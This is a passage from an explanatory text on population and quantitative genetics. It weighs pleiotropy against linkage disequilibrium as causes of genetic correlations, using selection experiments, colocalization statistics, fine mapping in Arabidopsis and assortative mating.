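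Conner and colleagues thought the divergence most likely came from loci that affect only one of the two lengths. But pleiotropic loci can also produce divergence if they affect the traits in different proportions, so moving two traits apart is not evidence against pleiotropy. Suppose half the loci raise filament length by 1 and tube length by 0.56, and the other half raise tube length by 1 and filament length by 0.56. With equal allele frequencies and no LD, the genetic correlation is 0.85, and every locus affects both traits in the same direction. Selection for longer filaments and shorter tubes will still move the traits apart, because it favours the plus alleles at the first group of loci and the minus alleles at the second.

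Conner and colleagues cite ten earlier experiments that selected against a correlation, and in eight of them the traits moved apart, as they did in the radishes. Most of those traits were positively correlated measures of size. Traits that compete for the same resources may be harder to separate, and few experimenters have tried to separate them.

### Coat colour in mice selected for growth

Selecting on one trait and watching another is especially informative when the second trait depends on a known gene. In the 1930s, geneticists noticed that mice with either of two recessive coat colours, brown and dilute, were often larger than other mice. Either the colour alleles themselves increased growth, or they were in LD with growth alleles at nearby loci. In the second case, selection for growth would change coat colour through hitchhiking, in which selection on one allele changes the frequency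 of another that occurs with it.

Hedrick (2013), in *Coat colour in mouse populations selected for weight gain*, analysed an experiment by Ralph Comstock and colleagues. They had crossed a brown, dilute inbred line with one that was neither brown nor dilute, so all the colour alleles started at a frequency of 0.5 and in maximum LD with neighbouring loci. They then bred from the mice that gained the most weight between 18 and 42 days of age, for 70 generations in one population and 45 in another. The average gain rose from 11.0 to 20.4 grams.

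A colour allele that increased growth by itself should have spread steadily in both populations until it replaced its alternative. The frequency of brown fell from 0.5 to about 0.2 in the first ten generations in both populations. It stayed there in the 70-generation population, but in the other it rose to nearly 0.7 by generation 36 and had fallen to 0.26 by generation 45. In the 70-generation population, dilute rose to 0.78 by generation 31 and then fell to about 0.2.

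For each generation, Hedrick also compared the difference in weight gain between the colours with the change in allele frequency that followed. In the early generations (up to generation 33 in one population and 18 in the other), the two were positively correlated at both loci in both populations. Later the correlation was weaker in all four cases and significant in none. LD would fade in this way. If *c* is 0.1, only 3% of *D* is left after 33 generations.

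The fading is modest evidence, since only two of the four early correlations were significant. The reversals are stronger evidence, as is a comparison with experiments that began from other mice. When MacArthur selected for large size in the 1940s, his mice became mostly brown and dilute. In the six lines that Keightley and Bulfield selected for large size, the frequency of the dilute allele fell to 0.15, and in their six lines for small size it rose to 0.84. If the allele had its own effect on growth, selection for large size should have changed its frequency in the same direction in both experiments. The direction can differ if the allele is in LD with growth loci, because the growth alleles linked to it depend on the founding line. A later analysis of Keightley and Bulfield's lines placed a growth QTL about 10 cM from the dilute locus.

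Drift alone can't explain the changes. The frequencies of the colour alleles shifted by an average of 0.053 per generation, compared with 0.044 in simulations of drift with an effective size of 40. The real populations had an effective size of about 60, so they should have drifted less than the simulated ones. In a line selected for low weight gain, the frequencies moved in the opposite direction from those in the high line. This also points to selection, but either pleiotropy or hitchhiking would produce it. Hedrick considers hitchhiking the main cause but does not completely rule out a pleiotropic effect.

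Fruit fly bristles seem to be a similar case. Long, Mullaney and colleagues (1995), in *High Resolution Mapping of Genetic Factors Affecting Abdominal Bristle Number*, selected flies for more or fewer abdominal bristles for 25 generations, keeping 25 of every 100 flies of each sex, and mapped the loci behind the response. They also mapped correlated changes in the sternopleural bristles, which grow on the side of the thorax. Nuzhdin, Dilda and Mackay (1999), in *The genetic architecture of selection response*, mapped direct and correlated responses for the same two kinds of bristle at high resolution. They bred chromosomes that combined segments from high and low lines, and placed them in flies with an otherwise uniform, unselected genome. If neighbouring variants cause the two responses, some of these chromosomes will carry one effect without the other, whereas if one variant causes both,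 the effects will always stay together.

Dudycha and colleagues report that the fly study found linkage more likely than pleiotropy to have caused the correlated responses. This result applies to the selection lines but may not hold for wild flies. Strong selection with few parents brings whole stretches of chromosome to high frequency, so hitchhiking can contribute more to a correlated response in the laboratory than to a correlation in nature.

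### Changing the correlation itself in white campion

Conner's team changed the means of two traits without changing their correlation. In *Elimination of a Genetic Correlation Between the Sexes via Artificial Correlational Selection*, Delph, Steven and colleagues (2011) tried to change the correlation itself. They worked with white campion (*Silene latifolia*), a species with separate male and female plants, and the two traits were flower size in males and flower size in females. Their genetic correlation was very high, so brothers of large-flowered females had large flowers too.

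No single campion has both traits, so the researchers had to select whole families. *Breaking Genetic Correlations*, an Oxford University Press teaching exercise based on the study, describes how they did this. For each family, they plotted the average width of the calyx, the ring of sepals around the flower, in males against the average in females. In three lines they bred from families that deviated from the main trend, and in three control lines they chose parents at random.

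In two of the three selected lines, the correlation dropped sharply in fewer than five generations, and in one it ended near zero. The team then selected for smaller flowers in females only, both in that line and in a control line with a correlation near 1. Male flowers shrank significantly less in the line that had lost its correlation, as the formula for the correlated response predicts.

The controls are evidence against one version of the LD explanation for the original correlation, in which the LD was between unlinked loci. Four generations of random mating remove 94% of *D* between such loci, yet at least one control line kept a correlation near 1. According to Dudycha and colleagues, Delph's team concluded that natural selection was probably the fundamental cause of the correlation. This conclusion is compatible with pleiotropy, because selection could have produced the correlation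 by favouring particular pleiotropic alleles.

Steven, Anderson and colleagues (2019), in *Rapid reversal of a potentially constraining genetic covariance*, used a similar method on two traits of male campions, the number of flowers and the thinness of the leaves. Males with more flowers tend to have thinner leaves, which raise their risk of dying in dry places. The researchers bred from eight of 120 families in the first round of selection and from eight of 24 in each of the next three. Each time, they chose four families with more flowers than usual for their leaf thickness and four with fewer, which kept the means of both traits roughly constant.

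| Population | Genetic covariance (± standard error) | Genetic correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Before selection | 116 ± 58 | 0.64 |
| Control line | 212 ± 162 | 0.52 |
| Selected line 1 | −174 ± 98 | −0.96 |
| Selected line 2 | 177 ± 174 | 0.47 |

The same treatment reversed the correlation in one line and had little effect on it in the other. The correlation in line 1 is statistically significantly negative, but its value of −0.96 depends on an estimate of genetic variance for flower number that is smaller than its own standard error. Steven and colleagues suggest that alleles with large effects changed in frequency, and that chance differences between the eight founding families of each line also contributed. If they are right, the reversal is weak evidence about whether pleiotropy or LD caused the original correlation.

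Their method can also create LD. Half the parents carry alleles for many flowers and thick leaves, and the other half carry alleles for few flowers and thin leaves. If the genetic values of the two groups differ by *d* in one trait and by −*e* in the other, mixing them adds −*de*/4 to the covariance among the parents. Loci that each affect only one trait would then be in negative LD, which could hide a positive covariance due to pleiotropy.

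Many experiments showing that the sexes can evolve apart quickly relied on selecting families, which is unlikely to happen in nature (Puixeu 2025). This makes the experiments a limited guide to evolution in the wild, but it does not weaken them as evidence that a correlation can change.

### The linkage disequilibrium that selection creates

Ordinary selection creates LD too. If a breeder adds up each plant's scores for two traits and keeps the plants with the highest totals, some will qualify mainly because of alleles that raise the first trait and others mainly because of alleles that raise the second. Among the chosen parents, these two kinds of alleles therefore occur together less often than chance predicts. This negative LD reduces genetic variance, a loss known as the Bulmer effect.

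In *Long-term comparison between index selection and optimal independent culling in plant breeding* (2021), Batista, Gaynor and colleagues simulated a crop with 10,000 loci, each affecting two traits. They set the genetic correlation between the traits at −0.50, although the breeder wanted to increase both. In each of 20 cycles, the breeder chose 50 parents from 5,000 plants by one of two methods. Index selection used a combined score for the two traits. Independent culling first discarded plants that were poor for one trait, then those that were poor for the other.

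Both methods made the correlation more negative. When the breeder could estimate genetic values almost perfectly, the correlation became 64% stronger under index selection and 29% stronger under culling. With poor estimates, the increases were 17% and 9%. Allele frequencies changed by similar amounts under the two methods, so Batista and colleagues attribute the larger increase under index selection to LD.

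Batista and colleagues point out that selection may have partly created the unfavourable correlations that breeders often attribute to pleiotropy. Breeders tend to make this assumption when a correlation survives many rounds of crossing, as the one between grain yield and protein content in cereals has. Batista and colleagues simulated a correlation that began as pure pleiotropy and found that LD strengthened it, so both can contribute to the same correlation.

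When experimenters select on the difference between two traits, as in the radishes, the Bulmer effect reduces the genetic variance of that difference and so tends to strengthen a positive correlation between the traits. With the campion method, the effect tends to weaken a positive correlation. In both cases, a few generations of random mating after the last round of selection would remove most of the LD between unlinked loci. If the campion correlation then rose back towards its old value, LD had been reducing it. If it stayed near zero, changes in allele frequency would be the more likely explanation, although persistent LD between closely linked loci could also be responsible.

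### Three causes of correlation in one breeding programme

Neyhart, Lorenz and Smith (2019), in *Multi-trait Improvement by Predicting Genetic Correlations in Breeding Crosses*, compared pleiotropy and linkage under the same selection programme. They simulated barley breeding with real marker data from North American lines and gave each trait 100 loci. In one version, every locus affected both traits. In the others, each locus for the first trait had a partner locus for the second, within 5 cM for tight linkage or 25 to 35 cM away for loose linkage. The genetic correlation started near 0.5 or −0.5.

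In each of ten cycles, the simulated breeder selected parents on the first trait alone, made 20 crosses and produced 50 inbred lines from each. Inbreeding takes several generations, so each cycle allows more recombination than a single generation of random mating. Among the inbred lines from a cross, the covariance between two loci is (1 − 2*c*)/(1 + 2*c*) of what it would be without recombination. This is 82% when *c* is 0.05 and about 37% when *c* is 0.23 (roughly 30 cM).

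The correlation moved towards zero in all three versions, fastest with loose linkage and slowest with pleiotropy. When it started at 0.5, one cycle made it close to zero or negative in both linkage versions. The second trait also stopped responding early in those versions, while under pleiotropy it kept changing with the first.

The speed of the decline is therefore a clue to the cause, but a breeder with a real population has only one curve and nothing to compare it with. The correlation declined even under pleiotropy, because selection and drift fix pleiotropic alleles, so a decline alone doesn't rule out pleiotropy. A slow decline doesn't rule out linkage either, because the "tight" pairs could be as much as 5 cM apart, and pairs much closer than that would look more like pleiotropic loci.

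Drift can make the curve even harder to interpret, because a limited number of parents can generate new LD. In Comstock's mice, the brown and dilute loci are on different chromosomes, yet Hedrick found significant LD between them in about a quarter of all generations. This was partly because the statistical test was too lenient when one colour combination was rare. But in simulations with 60 parents and no selection, the same test still found significant LD in 10% of generations, twice the 5% expected by chance. New LD can prolong a correlation that recombination was removing, or weaken one that pleiotropy maintains. Replicate lines help to reveal these effects, because drift is unlikely to shift all the lines in the same direction.

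In the barley simulation, Neyhart and colleagues also tracked pairs of alleles in which one was good for its trait and the other bad. With linkage, these pairs became rarer as recombination split them up and selection favoured better combinations, but under pleiotropy their frequency did not change. Trait measurements can't show this difference, so to look for it in a real population, a breeder would first have to know which variants affect each trait and where they lie.

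## Fine mapping: one causal variant or two close together

Random mating and artificial selection rarely separate closely linked loci, so geneticists also search the genome for the variants behind each trait. Pleiotropy causes the correlation if both searches lead to the same variant, and LD causes it if they lead to two neighbouring variants. But most searches only narrow the location to a region that contains many variants.

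### How crosses and association studies locate variants

To map QTLs, a geneticist crosses two inbred lines that differ in a trait, breeds another generation from the hybrids, and records which line's alleles each descendant carries at markers along the chromosomes. If descendants with line A's allele at a marker are taller on average than those with line B's, a variant that affects height probably lies nearby. Geneticists usually measure the evidence with the LOD score, the base-10 logarithm of how many times more probable the measurements are with a QTL at that position than without one.

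Such maps are coarse because the descendants inherit long blocks of chromosome. In a backcross with 200 offspring, only about two will have a recombination within any given centimorgan. The other 198 carry the same line's alleles at both ends of it, so they don't help show where in between a variant lies. A second round of recombination only doubles the number of useful offspring. The pig study cites an average uncertainty of 15.6 cM, an interval that would hold about 150 genes in a mammal with 20,000 genes on a map of 2,000 cM.

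A genome-wide association study (GWAS) uses existing individuals, often many thousands of people, instead of a cross. For each variant, researchers regress the trait on how many copies of one allele each person carries. The slope divided by its standard error is the variant's z-score. Because they test so many variants, researchers usually accept an association only if its p-value is below 5 × 10⁻⁸.

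Most people in a GWAS share ancestors only many generations back, so recombination has had far longer than in a cross to break up the blocks, and an association points to a much narrower region. Dozens of variants within that region may still be in strong LD, and they will all show nearly the same association whether or not they affect the trait.

### Fitting one position, then two

When two traits map to the same region, geneticists call the result statistical pleiotropy, because one variant or several could be responsible. In 1995, Jiang and Zeng devised a test to tell these cases apart in crosses between two lines. *Testing Pleiotropy vs. Separate QTL in Multiparental Populations* (Boehm, Chesler and colleagues, 2019) describes the test and extends it to populations with many founders.

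For every position in the region, the geneticist calculates how probable the measurements of both traits would be if one QTL at that position affected both. This probability is the likelihood of the position. The geneticist then repeats the calculation for every pair of positions, with one QTL for each trait, and compares the best result of each kind:

LOD = log₁₀ (highest likelihood for any pair of positions ÷ highest likelihood for one shared position)

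Models with one shared QTL and with two separate QTLs fit equally well unless some individuals have a recombination between the two candidate positions. Suppose a mouse has line A's alleles in the left half of the region and line B's in the right half. If a single QTL on the left affects both traits, both traits should tend towards line A's values. If each trait has its own QTL, one on the left and one on the right, the trait with the left QTL should tend towards line A's values and the other towards line B's.

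The two-position model always fits at least as well as the one-position model, because its two positions may be the same. The LOD is therefore zero or positive even when there is only one QTL, so the geneticist has to know how large it can become by chance. Jiang and Zeng took the threshold from a standard chi-squared distribution, which doesn't account for the search over many positions. Boehm and colleagues use a bootstrap instead. They simulate datasets from the best one-position model and run the whole test on each. The p-value is the share of simulated datasets with a LOD at least as high as the real data's.

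One version of the test for one locus against two is designed for Diversity Outbred mice, which descend from eight inbred lines through many generations of random mating. Each generation adds recombination, so these mice allow finer mapping than a simple cross. The model estimates an effect for each of the eight founder alleles and allows for relatedness among the mice. In simulations with a single shared locus, the test at the 5% level wrongly reported two loci in 2.5% to 4.5% of cases. It detected two loci reliably only if they had large effects and lay more than 1 cM apart, and it had less power when only one founder carried a different allele.

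Boehm and colleagues then applied the test to 261 mice and two behaviours that map to the same part of chromosome 8. The first is how long a mouse tolerates a hot plate, which measures pain sensitivity and for which earlier work had identified the gene *Hydin*. The second is how long a mouse spends in the light half of a box, which measures anxiety. The strongest signal was near 58 cM for the hot plate and near 55 cM for the light. The LOD was 1.2, meaning the data were about 16 times as probable under the best pair of positions as under the best single position. But 11% of the datasets simulated with one locus had a LOD at least that high, so the evidence for two loci was weak.

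A p-value of 0.11 is not evidence for pleiotropy either. The test assumes one shared locus, and a small sample may not provide enough evidence to reject that assumption. The effects of the founder alleles favour two loci. If a single locus with two alleles affected both behaviours, the eight founders would fall into the same two groups for each. Instead, the WSB and PWK alleles were associated with more time in the light, while the CAST and NZO alleles were associated with low values on the hot plate. Boehm and colleagues regard this as further support for two loci, though a single locus with more than two alleles could also produce different patterns for the two behaviours.

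### Weighing the variants in a region

A GWAS region contains a finite list of variants, so researchers can give each one a probability of being the cause. This is its posterior inclusion probability (PIP). In the simplest version, exactly one variant in the region is causal, and all are equally likely to be so before anyone looks at the data. For each variant, the researcher calculates a Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the data are if that variant affects the trait than if no variant does. Giambartolomei, Vukcevic and colleagues (2014), in *Bayesian Test for Colocalisation between Pairs of Genetic Association Studies*, use an approximation that requires only the variant's z-score and standard error:

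Bayes factor = √(1 − *s*) × exp(*s* *z*² / 2), with *s* = *W* / (*W* + *V*)

*V* is the squared standard error, and *W* is the variance that the researcher assumes in advance for the effect sizes. A variant's PIP is its Bayes factor divided by the sum of all the Bayes factors in the region. If four variants have Bayes factors of 600, 300, 80 and 20, their PIPs are 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02. A 95% credible set is the smallest group of variants whose PIPs add up to at least 0.95, here the first three.

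Many regions contain more than one causal variant. The program SuSiE ("sum of single effects") therefore models the region's influence on the trait as a sum of effects, each due to one variant. It estimates each effect in turn after subtracting the current estimates of the others, and repeats this until the estimates stabilize. Each effect has its own credible set, so a region with two causal variants should produce two sets.

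LD limits how small a credible set can be. Suppose variant A affects a trait and has an expected z-score of 6, while variant B has no effect but its genotypes correlate with A's at 0.99. B's expected z-score is then 0.99 × 6 = 5.94. The difference between the two scores averages 0.06, with a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.01), or about 0.14, so B will have the higher score in about a third of studies. For A to have the higher score in 97.5% of studies, its expected z-score would have to be about 28, which requires a sample 21 times as large. If the correlation is exactly 1, the two variants have the same score at any sample size.

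### Colocalization: five hypotheses

Giambartolomei and colleagues extended this reasoning to two traits. Their program, coloc, estimates the probability that the traits share a causal variant, without having to identify the variant. The original version assumes that the data for the two traits come from different people and that each trait has at most one causal variant in the region, which leaves five hypotheses.

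Let *B*ᵢ be the Bayes factor of variant *i* for trait 1, and *C*ᵢ its Bayes factor for trait 2. The researcher sets three prior probabilities for any one variant: π₁ that it affects only trait 1, π₂ that it affects only trait 2, and π₁₂ that it affects both.

| Hypothesis | Causal variants in the region | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| H0 | none | 1 |
| H1 | one, for trait 1 only | π₁ Σ *B*ᵢ |
| H2 | one, for trait 2 only | π₂ Σ *C*ᵢ |
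| H3 | two, a different one for each trait | π₁π₂ Σ *B*ᵢ*C*ⱼ, over all *i* ≠ *j* |
| H4 | one, shared by both traits | π₁₂ Σ *B*ᵢ*C*ᵢ |

The posterior probability of a hypothesis is its weight divided by the sum of the five weights. A high probability for H4 supports pleiotropy, and a high probability for H3 supports two separate variants, which may be in LD. If H0, H1 and H2 together have most of the probability, the study was too small to detect both associations. A low probability for H4 is therefore evidence against a shared variant only if the probability of H3 is high. Many researchers report colocalization when the probability of H4 exceeds 0.8.

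Giambartolomei and colleagues tested the method using blood lipid measurements from over 100,000 people and gene activity in 966 liver samples. An expression QTL, or eQTL, is a variant associated with how active a gene is. An earlier study had reported 38 cases in which a lipid association coincided with a liver eQTL. Giambartolomei and colleagues found support for a shared variant in 26 of them, and strong evidence for two different variants in several others, including *FRK* and LDL cholesterol.

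### Two variants that almost always occur together

Suppose variants A and B are in nearly perfect LD, with a correlation of 0.99, and two traits are strongly associated with both. For trait 1 the z-scores are 6.0 at A and 5.9 at B, and for trait 2 they are 5.9 at A and 6.0 at B. With a standard error of 0.02 and an expected spread of effects of 0.15, the value Giambartolomei and colleagues use for quantitative traits, the variant with the higher z-score has a Bayes factor 1.8 times the other's. The large factor shared by all the Bayes factors for a trait cancels out, so 1.8 and 1 can stand for them.

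| Variant behind trait 1 | Variant behind trait 2 | Product of Bayes factors |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | 1.8 × 1 = 1.8 |
| B | B | 1 × 1.8 = 1.8 |
| A | B | 1.8 × 1.8 = 3.24 |
| B | A | 1 × 1 = 1 |

The two rows with a shared variant add up to 3.6, and the two with separate variants to 4.24, so the data favour separate variants by a factor of only 1.18. A researcher who began with even odds would end with a 54% probability of separate variants.

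Coloc would still give the researcher a confident answer. *Variant-specific priors clarify colocalisation analysis* (Pullin and Wallace, 2025) cites earlier work that recommends 10⁻⁴ for π₁ and π₂ and 5 × 10⁻⁶ for π₁₂. With these priors, before the data are considered, a particular variant is 500 times as likely to affect both traits as a particular pair of variants is to affect one trait each (5 × 10⁻⁶ against 10⁻⁸). The probability of H4 in the example is 99.8%, even though the two traits have their strongest associations at different variants and the data slightly favor separate causal variants.

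In a region with 1,000 variants, these priors make H3 twice as probable as H4, because there are 999,000 ways to choose two separate variants and only 1,000 ways to choose one shared variant. H4 becomes more probable than H3 when both associations narrow down to the same few variants, because two causal variants placed at random would rarely be so close together. But causal variants are not placed at random. Pullin and Wallace show that eQTLs concentrate around where a gene's transcription begins. Where causal variants cluster like this, two separate ones will be in strong LD more often than the priors imply.

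The result can depend heavily on the priors. Near the gene *ANGPTL3*, 98 variants in strong LD were associated with LDL cholesterol and with the gene's activity in the liver. When Giambartolomei and colleagues lowered the prior probability of a shared variant, the posterior probability of H4 fell from 91% to 49%. If *n* variants are indistinguishable, the odds of a shared variant against separate ones are π₁₂ / ((*n* − 1)π₁π₂). For 98 variants, this gives a probability of 91% when π₁₂ is 10⁻⁵ and 51% when it is 10⁻⁶. The priors therefore closely reproduce the published figures without any information from the data about which variant is causal.

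Data from a different population may help tell two variants' effects apart when a larger sample from the same population would not. Variants that nearly always occur together in Europeans may occur separately in people of other ancestry, because LD depends on a population's history.

### Tests of constant ratios

The HEIDI test (for "heterogeneity in dependent instruments") checks whether the associations near an eQTL are consistent with one shared variant. *A cross-tissue transcriptome association study identifies key genes in essential hypertension* applied it to blood pressure and gene activity in 49 human tissues. If one causal variant changes a gene's activity by *a* and the trait by *b*, a neighbouring variant whose genotypes have a correlation of 0.7 with it will show effects of about 0.7*a* and 0.7*b* (with genotypes in standard units). The ratio of the trait effect to the gene-activity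 effect is therefore *b*/*a* for every neighbour. If one variant changes the gene's activity by *a* and another changes the trait by *b*, the ratio varies. A neighbour with correlations of 0.9 with the first and 0.5 with the second has a ratio of 0.56*b*/*a*, and one with the reverse correlations has a ratio of 1.8*b*/*a*. HEIDI tests whether the ratios differ by more than chance allows. A significant result is evidence for two variants, but a non-significant one may mean only that the sample was small or that the two variants are in such strong LD that the ratios hardly differ.

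Other tests of proportional effects rest on the same reasoning and need no prior probability for a shared variant. *A frequentist test of proportional colocalization after selecting relevant genetic variants* recommends using them alongside the Bayesian test when its result is inconclusive or sensitive to its priors. The two approaches disagreed in *Human genetics suggests differing causal pathways from HMGCR inhibition* (2026), which examined the gene for the enzyme that statins block. For body mass index and coronary artery disease, coloc gave a probability of 0.82 for a shared variant, but two proportionality tests rejected constant ratios, with p-values of 0.04 and 0.01.

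Both results could be correct, because a region can contain one pleiotropic variant and another that affects only one of the traits. Giambartolomei and colleagues point out that non-constant ratios mean the traits don't share all their causal variants in the region, but that they may still share one.

### Several causal variants, small samples and borrowed LD

The original version of coloc can be unreliable in regions with several causal variants, because its result depends on the strongest association for each trait. Giambartolomei and colleagues simulated regions in which the traits shared one variant and a separate variant also affected gene activity. The probability of a shared variant (H4) exceeded 0.9 in nearly half of the simulations, and the probability of distinct variants (H3) exceeded 0.9 in about a quarter. The same genetic arrangement could therefore produce strong support for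 either conclusion.

At *SYPL2*, for example, the main eQTL clearly did not match the association with LDL cholesterol. Adjusting for that eQTL revealed a weaker one, which had a more than 90% probability of sharing a causal variant with the cholesterol association. Later versions of coloc use SuSiE to separate the associations, then compare each credible set for one trait with each set for the other.

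Sample size matters for both traits. With 966 people for gene activity and 2,000 for the second trait, a shared variant had to explain nearly 2% of the variance in the second trait before the method detected it reliably. Most variants behind complex traits explain far less. If the causal variant is missing from the data, the probability of H4 tends to fall. In simulations, the lost probability went mainly to H0, H1 and H2, so the result is usually inconclusive rather than a false finding of two variants.

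SuSiE and HEIDI also require the correlations between variants. Researchers often have only published z-scores, not the participants' genotypes, so they take these correlations from a reference panel such as the 1000 Genomes Project. If the panel's correlations differ from those in the study, SuSiE can infer a causal variant that doesn't exist. Suppose two variants have z-scores of 6.0 and 5.0 in a study and a correlation of 0.99 in the panel. If only the first variant were causal, the second's expected score would be 5.94, with a standard deviation of 0.14. One causal variant could hardly produce both scores, so SuSiE will infer a second effect. But if the correlation among the study's participants is really 0.85, the expected second score is 5.1, and a single causal variant explains both.

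### How often colocalization is wrong

When the assumptions hold, false reports of a shared variant are rare. *Multi-ancestry colocalization approaches* (2026) simulated traits with different causal variants at four loci and tested four methods that combine data from several ancestries. All four methods gave a shared variant an average probability below 0.05. coloc_SuSiEx gave an average probability above 0.94 to the correct hypothesis, that the traits had two different causal variants.

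Performance falls when many variants in the region have effects. *High-definition likelihood inference of genetic colocalization reveals protein biomarkers* (2026) introduced an alternative method, HDL-C, and compared it with existing ones in simulations. The comparison used the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a method gives a higher score to a randomly chosen true case of colocalization than to a randomly chosen false one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

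Coloc had the highest AUC of all the methods when a region had one causal variant. When 10% of the variants in a region were causal, coloc's AUC ranged from 0.70 to 0.93, compared with 0.65 to 0.73 for its SuSiE version and 0.92 to 0.98 for HDL-C at its more lenient setting. HDL-C's developers designed this comparison, and regions with so many causal variants may be rare. Still, the results show that asking whether a region has one causal variant or two can be the wrong question.

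Error rates look much worse on real data. In *Extensive co-regulation of neighboring genes complicates the use of eQTLs* (2024), Tambets, Kolde and colleagues took variants that affect the level of a particular protein and tested whether colocalization with eQTLs identified the gene that encodes it, which is presumably the correct gene. Only 45.1% of the genes identified by the SuSiE version of coloc were correct, and it found 46.3% of the correct genes. Choosing the nearest gene was right 71.9% of the time and found 76.9% of the correct genes.

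These figures measure how well colocalization identifies genes, not how well it distinguishes one variant from two. A variant that alters a protein's level may also change the activity of a neighbouring gene. Colocalization with that neighbour counts as an error in the evaluation, even though the variant is shared and pleiotropic. Genes may also be missed because the data don't cover the relevant tissue. Pullin and Wallace, who ran a similar comparison, note that proteins in blood plasma come from many tissues and that their eQTL data covered only some of them.

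Shared effects on neighbouring genes seem to be common. *Design and interpretation of eQTL-GWAS colocalisation studies* (Reales, Pullin and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 1.3 million colocalization tests from one database and ran further tests for 14 immune-related diseases. Half of the GWAS associations in the database colocalized with an eQTL, as did 34% of those for the immune-related diseases. According to the study's preprint, 37% to 47% of the associations that colocalized did so with more than one gene. Much stricter thresholds barely reduced this share, which suggests most of these results are not chance findings. But a stricter threshold would not remove errors from near-perfect LD, where the priors can push the probability of H4 close to 1.

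Pullin and Wallace measured how much the priors matter by replacing the assumption that all variants are equally likely to be causal with one that favours variants near the start of the gene. This raised the share of correct matches that were found by at most 0.04 and the share of reported matches that were correct by at most 0.03. Among associations with at least a 50% probability of a shared variant, up to 14.1% crossed the 0.8 threshold in either direction.

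In one of these cases, an association with autoimmune disease colocalized with the activity of both *NEK6* and *PSMB7*. With the new priors, the probability of colocalization was 0.98 for *NEK6* but only 0.42 for *PSMB7*. The disease and eQTL data had not changed, so the preference for *NEK6* is only as reliable as the assumption about distance.

### Following one association to a single DNA letter

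Experimenters can go further than statistics when they can breed thousands of offspring and alter the DNA. Hanemian, Vasseur and colleagues did this in thale cress (*Arabidopsis thaliana*), a small weed that geneticists use as a model plant, in *Natural variation at FLM splicing has pleiotropic effects modulating ecological strategies* (2020). They crossed a Canary Islands strain, Can-0, with the standard laboratory strain, Col-0, and measured about 360 inbred lines descended from the cross. QTLs for plant size and leaf colour both mapped to the end of chromosome 1.

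To narrow the region, the researchers chose a line that still carried both parents' alleles in a segment of 2.3 million DNA letters within it. They screened 3,360 of the line's offspring for recombinations in that segment. These plants came from 6,720 gametes, so about seven gametes should have recombined within a stretch of 0.1 cM. By comparing plants with different breakpoints, the researchers reduced the region to about 35,000 letters and ten genes. At that density, the original segment would have held about 650 genes.

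Ten genes were still too many to establish pleiotropy, but one, *FLM*, stood out because it was already known to delay flowering, and the Can-0 version of the region made plants flower earlier as well as grow faster. A Col-0 mutant without a working *FLM* resembled plants with the Can-0 version in size, colour and flowering time. Inserting a Col-0 copy of the gene into the mutant restored normal flowering, but inserting a Can-0 copy did not.

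The two strains' copies encode the same protein. They differ in an intron, a stretch that the cell cuts out of the gene's RNA transcript before making the protein, in a process called splicing. In Can-0, one letter has changed from G to A, which creates a new signal for where the intron ends. The cell therefore stops cutting too early and leaves 17 extra letters in the transcript, which introduce a premature stop into the instructions for the protein. The researchers examined 27 transcripts from Can-0, and 26 contained the extra letters.

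To test that letter alone, Hanemian and colleagues put the A into an otherwise normal Col-0 copy of the gene and inserted it into the mutant. The altered copy did not restore flowering time, plant size or leaf colour. The rest of the copy was the working Col-0 version, so no neighbouring variant could explain the result, and one variant therefore affects all three traits. Mapping alone could not have shown this, because a second variant a few hundred letters away would almost never have separated from the first, even among 3,360 plants.

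The evidence is less direct for two other traits, because the researchers compared whole versions of the gene or region rather than plants that differed by one letter. Plants with the Can-0 version of the region had less leaf mass per unit of area and a higher rate of photosynthesis per gram of leaf. The mutant without *FLM* also had less leaf mass per area, but its increase in photosynthesis was not statistically significant. The researchers could not tell whether *FLM* acts on each trait separately or changes one of them, such as photosynthesis, which then alters the others.

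## Linkage disequilibrium between distant loci: assortative mating and population structure

Fine mapping compares variants within one small region, so it misses LD between variants on different chromosomes. Recombination halves that kind of LD every generation under random mating, but people don't mate at random. Assortative mating, in which partners resemble each other more than chance predicts, keeps renewing it. So does population structure, the division of a population into groups whose members mostly have children with each other.

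### Tall people who marry educated people

Partners may match on a single trait, such as height, or across traits, as when tall people tend to marry educated people. Suppose height and education each depend on many unlinked loci, and no locus affects both. Each trait has a variance of 1 and a heritability of 0.5, so its genetic variance is 0.5. The genetic correlation between the two traits starts at zero. People then choose partners so that the correlation between partners is 0.5 for height, for education, and for one partner's height with the other's education.

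The covariance between a mother's genetic value for height and the father's for education is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125 (the two heritabilities times the correlation between partners). The reverse pairing has the same covariance. A child inherits on average half of each parent's genetic value, so the genetic covariance between height and education among the children is a quarter of the sum, or 0.0625. Because partners also match on the same trait, each genetic variance rises to 0.5625. The genetic correlation among the children is therefore 0.0625/0.5625, or 0.11.

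These children choose partners in the same way. Recombination halves the covariance they carry, to 0.031, but their choice of partners adds 0.082, and the genetic correlation in the next generation is 0.18.

| Generation | Covariance left after recombination | Covariance added by partner choice | Genetic variance of each trait | Genetic correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 0.500 | 0 |
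| 1 | 0 | 0.063 | 0.563 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.082 | 0.613 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.057 | 0.098 | 0.654 | 0.24 |
| After many generations | 0.159 | 0.159 | 0.817 | 0.39 |

Border, Athanasiadis and colleagues (2022), in *Cross-trait assortative mating is widespread and inflates genetic correlation estimates*, simulated the same situation with realistic genotypes and also found genetic correlations of 0.11 after one generation and 0.24 after three.

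As when selection renews LD, the covariance levels off once recombination removes as much as partner choice adds. Veller and Coop describe the same balance for single alleles. A child first receives the height allele in one parent's gamete and the education allele in the other's. When the child forms its own gametes, recombination can bring the two alleles together in one gamete. If *T* is the covariance between an allele in one parent's gamete and an allele at the other locus in the other parent's gamete, then

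*D*′ = (1 − *c*)*D* + *cT*

*T* is zero under random mating, which gives the decay formula. If assortative mating stays constant, *D* approaches *T*, and the recombination fraction determines only how quickly *D* gets there. If people began choosing partners at random in the third generation, the covariance would fall from 0.154 to under 0.005 in five generations.

Real partners match less closely than in this example. *The Genetic Correlation between Height and IQ* (Keller et al., 2013) reports correlations of 0.18 between women's IQ and their partners' height, and 0.11 between men's IQ and their partners' height. With heritabilities of 0.5, these correlations would produce a genetic correlation of only 0.03 to 0.04 in the first generation.

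### LD score regression

Many estimates of human genetic correlations come from cross-trait LD score regression, which Bulik-Sullivan, Finucane and colleagues (2015) introduced in *An Atlas of Genetic Correlations across Human Diseases and Traits*. The method requires only the z-scores from two GWAS, so researchers can use it without access to individual genotypes.

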